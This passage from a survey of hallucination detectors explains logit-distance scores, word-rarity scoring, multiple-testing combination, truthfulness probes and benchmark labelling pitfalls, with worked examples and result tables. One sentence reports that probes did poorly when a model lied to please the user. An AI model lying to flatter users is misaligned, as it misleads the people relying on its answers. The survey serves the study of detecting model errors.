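The numerator is the gap between the two logits. The detector divides this distance by the length of *z* − *μ* and averages the result over the *k* strongest rivals:

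fDBD = (1/*k*) Σ *D*(*z*, *c*) / ‖*z* − *μ*‖.

For both scores, the detector then averages over all the tokens in the answer and treats a low value as suspicious.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the weight vector for "Canberra" is (2, 0), the one for "Sydney" is (0, 2), and there are no constants. A state of (3, 0) gives logits of 6 and 0. Its distance from the boundary is 2.12, so fDBD is 0.71 and NCI is 2.0. A state of (3, 2) gives logits of 6 and 4. Canberra still has the higher logit, but the distance falls to 0.71, fDBD to 0.20 and NCI to 1.66.

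Liu and colleagues tested the scores on three sets of reasoning questions: CSQA (multiple-choice common sense), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics). They counted any wrong final answer as a hallucination. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

| Model and method | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | | | |
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
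| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| **Qwen-2.5-7B** | | | |
| Perplexity | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| NCI | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

fDBD had the highest score in every column, or tied for it, though some margins are small and AQuA has only 254 questions. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT used just three samples per question. Raising the number to ten hardly helped SelfCheckGPT on AQuA, where it reached 0.665. Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results of the sampling methods to the variety of valid reasoning paths, a difficulty that a detector could avoid by comparing only the final answers.

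Most of fDBD's advantage over perplexity comes from considering the closest competing token. On CSQA with the Llama model, fDBD reached 0.686 with one competing token, 0.692 with 1,000 and 0.682 with the entire vocabulary. Distant competing tokens, such as irrelevant symbols, seem to add mostly noise.

A test of NCI casts further doubt on using distance from typical states to detect hallucinations. When Liu and colleagues used the average state, estimated from CSQA's own training questions, as the reference point, NCI scored 0.628, slightly below perplexity. It scored 0.661 when the reference was instead the point where the model least favors any one token, calculated from the model's weights. NCI and fDBD come from research on unfamiliar inputs, but here they measure something closer to how strongly the model favors one token over the others.

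The NCI and fDBD scores add little delay. On the Llama model, generation took 31.9 milliseconds per token without a detector, 32.5 with NCI and 32.7 with fDBD, an increase of about 2%. However, both are white-box scores, because they require access to the model's final internal state and output weights.

The results carried over unevenly to a larger model, Qwen-3-32B. On GSM8K, fDBD scored 0.806 and perplexity 0.769, but NCI scored 0.758, just below perplexity. The advantage can also shrink on trivia questions, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long. This may be because an average over three tokens contains far less information than an average over a page of reasoning, although Liu and colleagues leave the cause open. If a model strongly prefers a wrong token at every step, its states lie far from the boundary, and both fDBD and NCI wrongly suggest that the answer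 is correct.

### Unusual words

A detector can do without the model's internals altogether and compare only the words with those of ordinary text. In *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, Alex Bogdan and Adrian de Valois-Franklin start from a regularity in language. If one ranks words from most to least common, their frequencies fall along a predictable curve:

frequency of the word at rank *r* = *C* / (*r* + *q*)ˢ,

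where *q* flattens the curve for the commonest words, *s* sets how quickly it falls and *C* scales it. The researchers fitted this curve to text from six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in five subject areas. The fit explained more than 94% of the variation in 34 of 36 cases. Subject mattered more than model, in that GPT-5.1's news writing resembled the news writing of a small Qwen model more than it resembled GPT-5.1's own code. A single reference table can therefore serve many models. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin built theirs from four billion tokens of Wikipedia.

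The detector looks up each token's rank in that table and compares it with the token's rank in the passage:

rank deviation = log₂(rank in Wikipedia / rank in the passage).

In one example, "phosphorylation" is about the 45,000th most common word in Wikipedia but the third most common in a short paragraph on biochemistry, so its deviation is log₂(45,000/3), or nearly 14 bits. The method's main weakness is that a correct paragraph about phosphorylation would get the same score as an incorrect one.

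Specialised vocabulary makes large deviations normal in some fields. The variance of the deviation was 8.6 in news and 19.5 in code, so the researchers propose giving the Wikipedia reference less weight where the variance is high. This adjustment improved detection on three of five benchmark tasks and worsened it on the other two. If token probabilities are available, the detector can also combine them with the word ranks.

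Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin sort errors into three tiers according to whether they should leave a trace in word frequencies.

| Tier | Typical errors | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented names, places and quantities; out-of-place rare words | 0.60–0.95 |
| 1.5 | Wrong relationships or circumstances | 0.55–0.65 |
| 2 | False facts and faulty reasoning in ordinary vocabulary | About 0.50 |

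Their pilot tests only partly supported the tiers. On FRANK, a set of news summaries with human-marked errors, the overall AUROC was 0.585. It was 0.646 for names and other details that did not appear in the article, while detection of errors such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person was indistinguishable from chance. But a second analysis of FRANK, which used only the ranks of names, dates and quantities, reversed the predicted order, with an AUROC of 0.559 for details from outside the article and 0.604 for wrong relationships.

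Results were similarly mixed on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Using the score to choose among candidate answers raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.8%. The AUROC was 0.94 for one category about time but only 0.42 to 0.45 for categories such as science and politics, where false answers use the same vocabulary as true ones.

A third benchmark, HaluEval, shows how easily an irrelevant feature can be mistaken for a signal of hallucination. Its correct answers to questions are mostly short names, while its hallucinated answers are full phrases, so answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.965. Adding the rank-frequency score did not improve this result. On HaluEval's dialogues, the score added 0.017 to the AUROC of length alone, and on its summaries the score did no better than chance. Length can also be related to hallucination outside artificial benchmarks.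 Agnimo and colleagues found that 85% of the longest fifth of one model's source-based answers contained hallucinations, compared with 27% of the shortest fifth.

The simplest version of the score may be as good as the elaborate ones. In one analysis, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin looked only at names of people, organisations and places, and counted a name as unsupported if none of its main words appeared in the article. Rarity in Wikipedia alone had an AUROC of 0.622, while the versions that also used the passage or the model's probabilities scored 0.580 and 0.606. The researchers haven't yet compared their fitted curve with a plain table of word frequencies, which would show whether the curve is needed.

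The score's main advantage is speed. It took 0.139 milliseconds per passage on an ordinary processor when the detector already had a list of the names in the text, and 10.5 milliseconds when it had to find them. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin describe the score as up to 100,000 times faster than detectors that sample repeated answers, but this compares the 0.139 milliseconds with an estimated 20,000 for the sampling detectors. They projected that estimate from published settings and didn't run those detectors on the same machine. Including the time to find names reduces the factor to about 2,000. Both researchers are principals of the company Evolutionairy AI and are preparing a patent application for the method. They present the score only as a first filter, and it isn't accurate enough for a larger role.

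### Combining several scores

Different scores fail on different tasks, so a system might use several at once. However, flagging an answer whenever any score looks bad increases false alarms. If four detectors each wrongly flag 10% of correct answers, together they could wrongly flag up to 40%.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, adapt a statistical procedure that keeps the combined rate under control. It begins with a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly. For each score, the detector calculates how unusual a new case would be among them:

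*p* = (1 + number of calibration cases that score at least as high) / (1 + size of the calibration set).

If 19 of 999 calibration cases score at least as high as the new one, *p* is 20/1,000, or 0.02. This conversion puts scores with different units on one scale. The chance that the answer is false also depends on the base rate of false answers, so a *p* of 0.02 does not mean that chance is 98%.

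The detector then sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With *K* scores and a target false positive rate of *α*, it flags the case if, for any position *j* in the list,

*p*₍ⱼ₎ ≤ (*j*/*K*) × *α* / [(1 + *ε*)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*)].

The sum in the denominator allows for scores that rise and fall together, and *ε* is a small margin for the limited size of the calibration set. With four scores, a target of 10% and a negligible *ε*, the thresholds are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Suppose the four *p*-values are 0.020, 0.022, 0.30 and 0.40. The smallest is above its threshold of 0.012, but the second smallest is below 0.024, so the detector flags the case. The detector can flag a case because of one extreme score or several moderately unusual ones.

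If the calibration set is large enough, the procedure keeps the false positive rate at or below the target with a probability that the operator chooses in advance. The required size depends on the target, the margin, that probability and the number of scores, but not on the model. The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions, and it does not ensure a minimum recall.

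The guarantee also applies to questions rather than individual answers. The researchers counted a question as correctly answered if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers shared enough wording with the reference answer. A question that the model gets right 15 times out of 20 therefore counts as one that produces hallucinations. If the system flags one of those 15 correct answers, the user sees a false alarm, but it is not counted as one under the guarantee.

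Li, Magesh and Veeravalli combined four scores that all measure agreement among repeated answers, and tested them with four open models on two question sets. At a 10% false positive rate, the combination caught between 57% and 71% of the hallucination-prone questions in CoQA, whose questions are about supplied passages, and between 82% and 91% of those in TriviaQA. The score based on shared wording was the best of the four on CoQA for one model, catching 73%, but it caught only 30% on TriviaQA for another. An operator would not know in advance which single score would be best, but the combination was never the worst choice and stayed within 4.5 percentage points of the best one.

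These experiments did not test the guarantee. The calibration sets of 1,000 questions were too small to make it strong, and the researchers set the overall threshold empirically to reach the 10% rate. They also did not try mixing scores of different kinds. The procedure could combine perplexity, fDBD or word rarity with agreement among answers, which might catch errors that any one kind of score misses.

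## What can a detector learn from labelled errors?

Most of the detectors described so far work without labelled examples of wrong answers. One theoretical result suggests that such labels are often necessary, although it concerns a stricter task than flagging individual answers.

### Why true examples may not be enough

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) treats detection as a game. An adversary picks *K*, the set of all true statements, from a list of candidate sets that the detector knows. It also picks *G*, the set of everything the language model can output. The model hallucinates if *G* contains anything outside *K*. The adversary then shows the detector true statements one at a time, in any order, and must eventually show each one. After each statement, the detector may ask whether particular statements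 belong to *G* or to a candidate set, and then guesses whether the model hallucinates. The detector wins if all its guesses are right from some point on.

In their example, the statements are whole numbers, and each candidate set contains the multiples of one number. Suppose the set of true statements, *K*, is the even numbers. A model that outputs the multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, while one that outputs the multiples of 3 does, because 3 is odd. However, every even number also belongs to the candidate set of all whole numbers, and if that were *K*, neither model would hallucinate. The detector therefore can't succeed just by discarding candidates that conflict with the examples.

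A detector can win on this collection, although Karbasi and colleagues state that none can. The smallest member of each set identifies it, and the adversary must eventually show that number. The detector can assume that *K* contains the multiples of the smallest number shown so far and check *G* against that set.

No detector succeeds on a slightly different collection, by an argument adapted from E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on language learning. Let the candidates be {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers, and let the model output every positive whole number. The adversary shows 1 repeatedly until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates, which it must eventually do because *K* could be {1}. The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector makes the same guess again, then 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so *K* is the infinite set and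 the model never hallucinates, yet the detector wrongly guesses infinitely many times that it does.

The general theorem is that detection is possible exactly when the collection is identifiable in the limit, meaning that a learner can eventually settle on the right candidate from members of *K* alone. A learner that has found *K* can check the contents of *G* against it one by one. Conversely, a learner with a working detector can test each candidate as if it were a model's output. It uses the true examples to rule out candidates that lack a true statement and the detector to rule out those that contain a false one, then picks the first candidate left on the list. Few collections are identifiable, so Karbasi and colleagues regard the theorem as largely negative.

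Labelled errors reverse the result. If the adversary must show every possible statement, true and false, with a correct label, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. The detector checks whether *G* contains any statement labelled false. If the model can output a falsehood, that falsehood will eventually appear with its label.

This strategy amounts to looking up errors in a growing list, so it can't judge a statement that nobody has labelled yet. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a detector can generalise from labelled errors to new ones, which a practical detector must do.

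The negative result is also limited. It covers a setting without prompts, where the detector gives a single verdict on everything a model can output, and one falsehood among infinitely many statements counts as hallucination. A detector that catches 80% of false answers and raises some false alarms would fail in this setting but could still be useful. The setting also leaves out token probabilities and internal states, which practical detectors can use. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can still work when some labels are wrong.

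### How a probe works

Most of the practical detectors that learn from labels are probes. To build one, a researcher runs the target model on many questions and records its internal state at a chosen layer and token. In a model with about seven billion parameters, that state is typically a list of 4,096 numbers. The researcher labels each answer as correct or hallucinated, then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the state. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

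*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *h* is the internal state, *p* is the estimated probability of a hallucination, and training determines the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Suppose a state has only two numbers, *w* is (2, −1) and *b* is −0.5. A state of (1, 0.5) then gives *p* = σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and a state of (0, 1) gives *p* = σ(−1.5) ≈ 0.18. The target model already computes *h* as it writes, so scoring a new answer adds almost no computation.

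The strength of a detector's signal depends on which token it reads. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that researchers usually read the last token, because by then the model can draw on the whole response. Earlier work found a stronger signal at the tokens that state the answer itself. Models often give the answer early, so the study reads the end of the first sentence instead.

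### SAPLMA

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced an early probe called SAPLMA. Azaria and Mitchell built 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by swapping entries in tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a small neural network on a model's internal states for five topics and tested it on the sixth.

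Half the sentences were true, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. SAPLMA's accuracy averaged 71% with the open model OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B, using the best layer of each. With Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. OPT itself averaged only 54% when it was given a few labelled examples and asked directly whether a sentence was true.

The model read these sentences rather than writing them. In a more realistic test, OPT wrote 245 factual sentences, and three people checked them. SAPLMA's accuracy dropped to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, because it rated too many plausible sentences as true. Using 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold raised accuracy on the rest to 71% at the best layer. GPT-4, which judged only the text of the sentences, was right 84% of the time.

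### Learning from uncertainty instead of truth

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid the laborious collection of truth labels by training a probe to predict semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among repeated answers to the same question. For each training question, they record the model's internal state for one answer, then sample ten more answers and compute their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high and low entropy groups and train a linear probe on the recorded states to tell the two groups apart.

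Across four question-answering datasets and several models with up to 70 billion parameters, the probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. Their predictions also changed with the model's certainty. When Llama 2 7B received a passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too. However, the probes detected hallucinations less well than full semantic entropy, and they probably miss consistent errors just as it does.

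The probes worked almost as well on the model's state just before it began to answer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained a more elaborate probe to detect hallucinations. Applied before the model answered, it outperformed a linear probe applied to the finished answer in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. A system could re-route a question based on such a probe's score before using any computation to generate an answer.

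### Reading every layer

A single layer may not contain all the useful information. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) proposes cross-layer attention probing, or CLAP, which takes the state at the last token of the answer from every layer. It compresses each state and feeds the sequence to a small transformer, which learns how much weight to give each layer. CLAP scores whole answers, and "fine-grained" in the title refers to distinguishing correct from wrong answers to the same question.

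Suresh and colleagues trained CLAP on up to 5,000 questions per dataset, each with eight or ten extra sampled answers. They tested it on two trivia-style question sets and one reasoning task. Its average AUROC on the models' most probable answers ranged from 0.69 to 0.89 across five models with two to eight billion parameters. CLAP beat a linear probe on the last layer by at most 0.026, and it did slightly worse than the probe on one model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the newest of the five, an entropy score that needed no training did slightly better than CLAP, at 0.697 against 0.690.

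### Flagging invented details as they appear

A token-level detector scores every token, so it can flag an invented name or date while the model is still writing. A single score for a long answer doesn't show a verifier which part to check.

Token uncertainty alone is a poor guide to hallucination. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes work by Snel and Oh in which entropy detected the first token of a hallucinated passage with an AUROC near 0.8 but performed close to chance on later tokens. Once a model has begun an invented name, the rest of the name may be easy to predict.

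In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag hallucinated entities such as people, dates and citations. They prompted models for detailed answers about specialist topics, famous people, research and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. They counted the last two as hallucinations. They trained the probes for their two main models on about 25,000 answers, including some short trivia answers.

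An entity often spans several tokens, and the error may be in only one of them, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". Training therefore rewards the probe for giving a high score to at least one token in a false entity and a low score to every token in a supported one. The entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with adapters, small additions to the target model's weights that make errors easier to detect. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, with recall measured at a 10% false positive rate.

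| Test | Linear probe, AUROC | Linear probe, recall | With adapters, AUROC | With adapters, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.87 | 65% | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.87 | 65% | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.95 | 86% | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.86 | 69% | 0.88 | 65% |

On LongFact, a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text had an AUROC of 0.71. Even so, only about 44% of the adapter probe's flags would be right if 10% of the entities in such answers were false.

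Claude's labels contain errors. A person who checked the labels for 50 entities agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught 81% of them but wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities as false. The long-answer tests use the same process, so a probe that had learned to copy Claude's mistakes would be scored as correct when it repeated them.

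Adapters can also change what the model writes. Training the adapter with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions nearly removed this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, and the AUROC stayed at 0.89.

In another test, the system stopped writing and declined to answer as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold. Accuracy rose on the questions it still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. A pipeline that sends flagged answers to a verifier could recover some of the correct ones.

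Entity probes are less suited to detecting false relationships between real things. If an answer says a real scientist was born in the wrong city, neither the scientist's name nor the city's is invented. Long reasoning poses a different problem, because each step builds on everything before it. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that when a probe combines the states of all tokens so far, new steps change the combined state less and less, which makes later errors harder to detect.

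### What happens when a probe moves

Operators will often want to use a probe on questions unlike its training data, and how well it works varies with how different the questions are. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers scored within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes when tested on short answers. Probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below specialised probes on long answers, however many training examples they had. Short answers are therefore a poor substitute for long ones in training, although they are easier to label.

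Two studies of "hallucination neurons", individual units in a model whose activity helps predict errors, reached opposite conclusions about whether a detector trained on one dataset works on others. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) trained a probe on TriviaQA, which scored 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on another set of general questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that detectors trained in one field, such as general knowledge, law or finance, failed in others, sometimes scoring below chance. The first study used only question-and-answer datasets, which may explain part of the difference.

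Studies of semantic entropy probes conflict in a similar way. Kossen and colleagues found that these probes beat probes trained on correctness by about 8 to 10 AUROC points for short answers and 2 to 6 for longer ones, on datasets outside the probes' training data. They suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, while a probe trained on correctness may learn clues specific to its training questions. Suresh and colleagues report that their CLAP probe, which learns from correctness, beat semantic entropy probes by a relative 15% to 45% on unfamiliar datasets. But CLAP can still be a weak detector on such datasets. With Llama 7B, its AUROC fell from 0.82 on TriviaQA to 0.57 when it was applied to questions about which country a city is in.

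A probe's threshold may stop working on a new subject even if the probe still ranks answers well. *HalluScan* (2026) took thresholds chosen on one subject and applied them to another, for several kinds of detector and for subjects with hallucination rates from 2.5% to 93%. Thresholds chosen where hallucinations were common had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.06 where hallucinations were rare.

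*CHORD* (2026) trained SAPLMA, semantic entropy probes and a third probe on one model's internal states, then applied them directly to another model's. The probes' performance dropped to nearly random when they were moved between three models of about eight billion parameters each. The models' states had the same number of dimensions, but these evidently did not carry the same information.

Alternatively, the probe can stay attached to its own model, which then reads the other model's answer. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with five models, the probe's AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's answers. Probes on larger models did better, and *Prompt Embedding Probes* likewise found that the size of the reading model seemed to matter more than whether it had written the answer. This method can check closed models whose internal states are unavailable, but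 it requires running a second model over each answer.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) uses such an observer to find claims that a supplied document doesn't support. The observer's AUROC was 0.89 with all tasks pooled and 0.86 when averaged across tasks. But its F1 score fell from 0.76 to about 0.40 for two models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time.

### Truth, confidence or surface features?

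These uneven results have led to a dispute about what probes detect. Azaria and Mitchell argue that a model's internal state represents whether a statement is true. When they trained the same classifier on sentence representations from BERT, an older language model, it averaged only 54% accuracy. Obvious differences in wording are therefore unlikely to explain SAPLMA's success. Sentence probability doesn't explain it either. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", but SAPLMA rated the false sentence 3% likely to be true and the true one 62%.

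*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four. The probes did poorly when a model lied to please the user, or when the prompt asked it to pretend to be dishonest and the user therefore expected a false statement.

Other evidence suggests that detectors learn surface features. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. The further the new wording was from ordinary text, the worse probes separated true from false, in all four model families tested. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline didn't happen because the probes had learned only the original wording. It also occurred on questions that the model had answered correctly in their usual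 form.

Kossen and colleagues found that their probes could use a shortcut on biomedical questions, where they scored unusually well. Many of these questions ask for yes or no, which allows few different answers, so a probe could predict low entropy just by recognising the type of question.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer a third explanation, that probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling something it learned. For example, Barack Obama is strongly associated with Chicago in training text. That association can lead a model to produce a true statement about where Obama studied or a false one about where he was born, through much the same internal process.

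To test this, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if blocking changed the predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, and "unassociated" otherwise. For Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. For a Mistral model, the AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.63.

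This method selects associated errors partly because they resemble correct answers inside the model, so some of the difficulty in detecting them comes from how they were selected. They made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors about the most popular subjects.

The recall explanation accounts for more of the evidence than a simple truth signal does, although with a score of 0.69 the internal states could also carry some information about truth. The explanation also implies a limit on what labels can achieve. In Karbasi and colleagues' game, a label shows whether a particular statement is correct. A probe has to classify new answers from internal states, and labels can't improve it where true and false answers produce the same states. Cheang and colleagues got the scores of 0.69 and 0.63 after training their probes on 1,000 labelled associated errors. Training on both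 kinds of error also made Llama's unassociated errors harder to detect, lowering the AUROC from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

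## How accurate are the detectors?

The accuracy figures so far mostly come from studies that chose their own models, questions and labels, so an AUROC of 0.85 in one study may be no better than 0.75 in another. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues tried to remove these differences by running 16 detectors on the same set of answers. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote the answers to tasks from 17 datasets. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared each answer with reference answers and labelled it as correct, a hallucination or an abstention.

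The table gives the AUROC of five detectors, averaged over the four models. SelfCheckGPT is the version that uses an entailment model.

| Detector | Question answering | Summarisation | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
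| SAPLMA (a probe) | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Accuracy depended heavily on the task. The best detector for each model averaged between 0.75 and 0.78 over all 17 datasets, but no detector scored above 0.70 on summarisation with any of the four models. Accuracy also depended on the model. On tool use, for example, perplexity scored 0.83 with one Llama model and 0.66 with a smaller one.

A larger model did not make hallucinations easier to detect. When Li and colleagues repeated part of the test with Llama 3.3 70B, SAPLMA averaged 0.76 on seven datasets, compared with 0.81 on the same datasets with Llama 3.1 8B.

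Extra computation did not reliably improve accuracy. In a timing test with the smallest model, perplexity took 4.5 seconds to process up to 100 answers, while semantic entropy took 444 seconds.

### What the OpenHalDet scores leave out

SAPLMA had an advantage over the other four detectors in the table because Li and colleagues trained it separately on 60% of the answers from each dataset and tested it on another 20% from the same dataset. Its 0.89 on tool use therefore shows how well a probe works when an operator has labelled answers to very similar tasks. Probes often do much worse on unfamiliar tasks.

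MIND, another of the best detectors in OpenHalDet, had the same advantage. Its inventors designed it to learn without human labels, but Li and colleagues trained it on answers already marked as correct or hallucinated, so that it would work across all their tasks.

Li and colleagues also excluded abstentions, such as "I don't know." A deployed detector has to score these replies too, and it may flag them.

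The lowest reported AUROCs are probably too high. Li and colleagues used the test answers to choose the direction of each detector's score, and they report no AUROC below 0.50, so they appear to have reflected lower results around 0.50, turning 0.42 into 0.58, for example. An operator without labelled answers couldn't do this. Reflection also makes a useless detector look slightly useful, because results that fall below 0.50 by chance are moved above it.

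This effect is largest in small test sets. One of the two code datasets had only 33 test answers for one model, so random scores would average almost 0.59 after reflection. The summarisation dataset had 200 test answers for the same model, and random scores there would average about 0.53. Stated confidence and semantic entropy both scored 0.53 on summarisation, so they may have done no better than guessing.

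### Why did semantic entropy do so badly?

Semantic entropy averaged 0.62 on question answering in Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet, well below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found across their tasks and models. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their method suggests some possible reasons.

The choice of questions and models can't fully explain the difference in scores. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) also tested semantic entropy on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions, with labels from GPT-4o-mini. Semantic entropy scored 0.83 there but only 0.71 in OpenHalDet.

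Li and colleagues drew five extra answers per question, compared with ten in The Illusion of Progress. But SelfCheckGPT scored 0.92 on the same trivia questions with the same five answers, so those answers contained plenty of useful information.

A more likely cause is how the benchmark weights the answers. It weights each one by the probability of its whole text, without adjusting for length, and longer texts tend to be less probable because they contain more tokens. A single short answer can therefore get nearly all the weight and hide a real disagreement. Suppose two sampled answers disagree and their log-probabilities are −20 and −25. The first gets 99.3% of the weight, so the semantic entropy is only 0.04 nats, compared with 0.69 nats if the weights were equal.

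The results on mathematics, where answers include long reasoning, fit this explanation. Semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.62, while a simple measure of shared wording among the same sampled answers scored between 0.69 and 0.82. Li and colleagues also replaced the entailment model that some earlier versions used, because it wouldn't run with their software. Their result is therefore weak evidence against semantic entropy in general, but it shows how much a detector's accuracy can depend on details of its implementation.

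### How labels change the result

A detector's measured accuracy also depends on who or what decides which answers are wrong. Many studies have used ROUGE-L, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference text. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, and combines the sequence's share of each text into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers commonly count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

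In one example from Janiak and colleagues, a model is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813", so only one of the reply's 12 words matches. The reply is correct, but it scores about 0.15 and counts as a hallucination. In another, the model says that a television season had "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.5 and counts as correct.

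These errors can greatly change the results. Janiak and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. ROUGE-L labelled 7.8% of the model's answers as correct, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.0% as correct. Detectors that favoured short answers would have scored well under the ROUGE-L labels, because long answers nearly always fell below the threshold for being correct.

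When Janiak and colleagues replaced the ROUGE-L labels with GPT-4o-mini's, the AUROC of perplexity on these answers dropped from 0.852 to 0.584. They describe this as a drop of up to 45.9%, but they divided the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Since an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, perplexity lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over chance.

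The change was much smaller for some other combinations. The table shows the average AUROC over three question sets when the models received no example answers.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L labels | Llama 3.1 8B, model labels | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral 7B, model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
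| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

EigenScore measures how much the model's internal states vary across repeated answers. It was the best of the three detectors under ROUGE-L labels for both models, but semantic entropy was the best under GPT-4o-mini's labels. The choice of labels can therefore change which detector ranks first in a study.

### How good are the model's labels?

Janiak and colleagues checked both kinds of label against human judgement. Three people independently assessed 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions and agreed with one another fairly well. ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini each caught 96% of the answers people considered wrong, but people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels, compared with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. One passage in the paper contradicts these figures by describing ROUGE-L as precise but prone to missing hallucinations.

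Janiak and colleagues selected the 200 answers to study cases where ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, so both were probably more accurate on ordinary answers. But if the two had disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would have caught each hallucination, and they couldn't both have caught 96%. Either the sample included some answers on which they agreed, or one of the figures is wrong.

Even so, the study is a reason for caution about OpenHalDet, which takes all its labels from GPT-4o-mini. Random labelling errors would make a good detector look less accurate than it is, while errors that follow a pattern a probe can learn would make the probe look more accurate than it is.

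Li and colleagues exclude refusals, while Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations. The difference matters little when refusals are rare, but Llama refused 924 of 4,150 questions in one of Janiak and colleagues' tests, so a detector could score well there partly by recognising refusals.

### Answer length as a baseline

Janiak and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones and to vary more in length, so they tested detectors that use only length. The table gives average AUROCs over the same three question sets, with GPT-4o-mini's labels, when the models were first given five examples of short answers.

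| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length across ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
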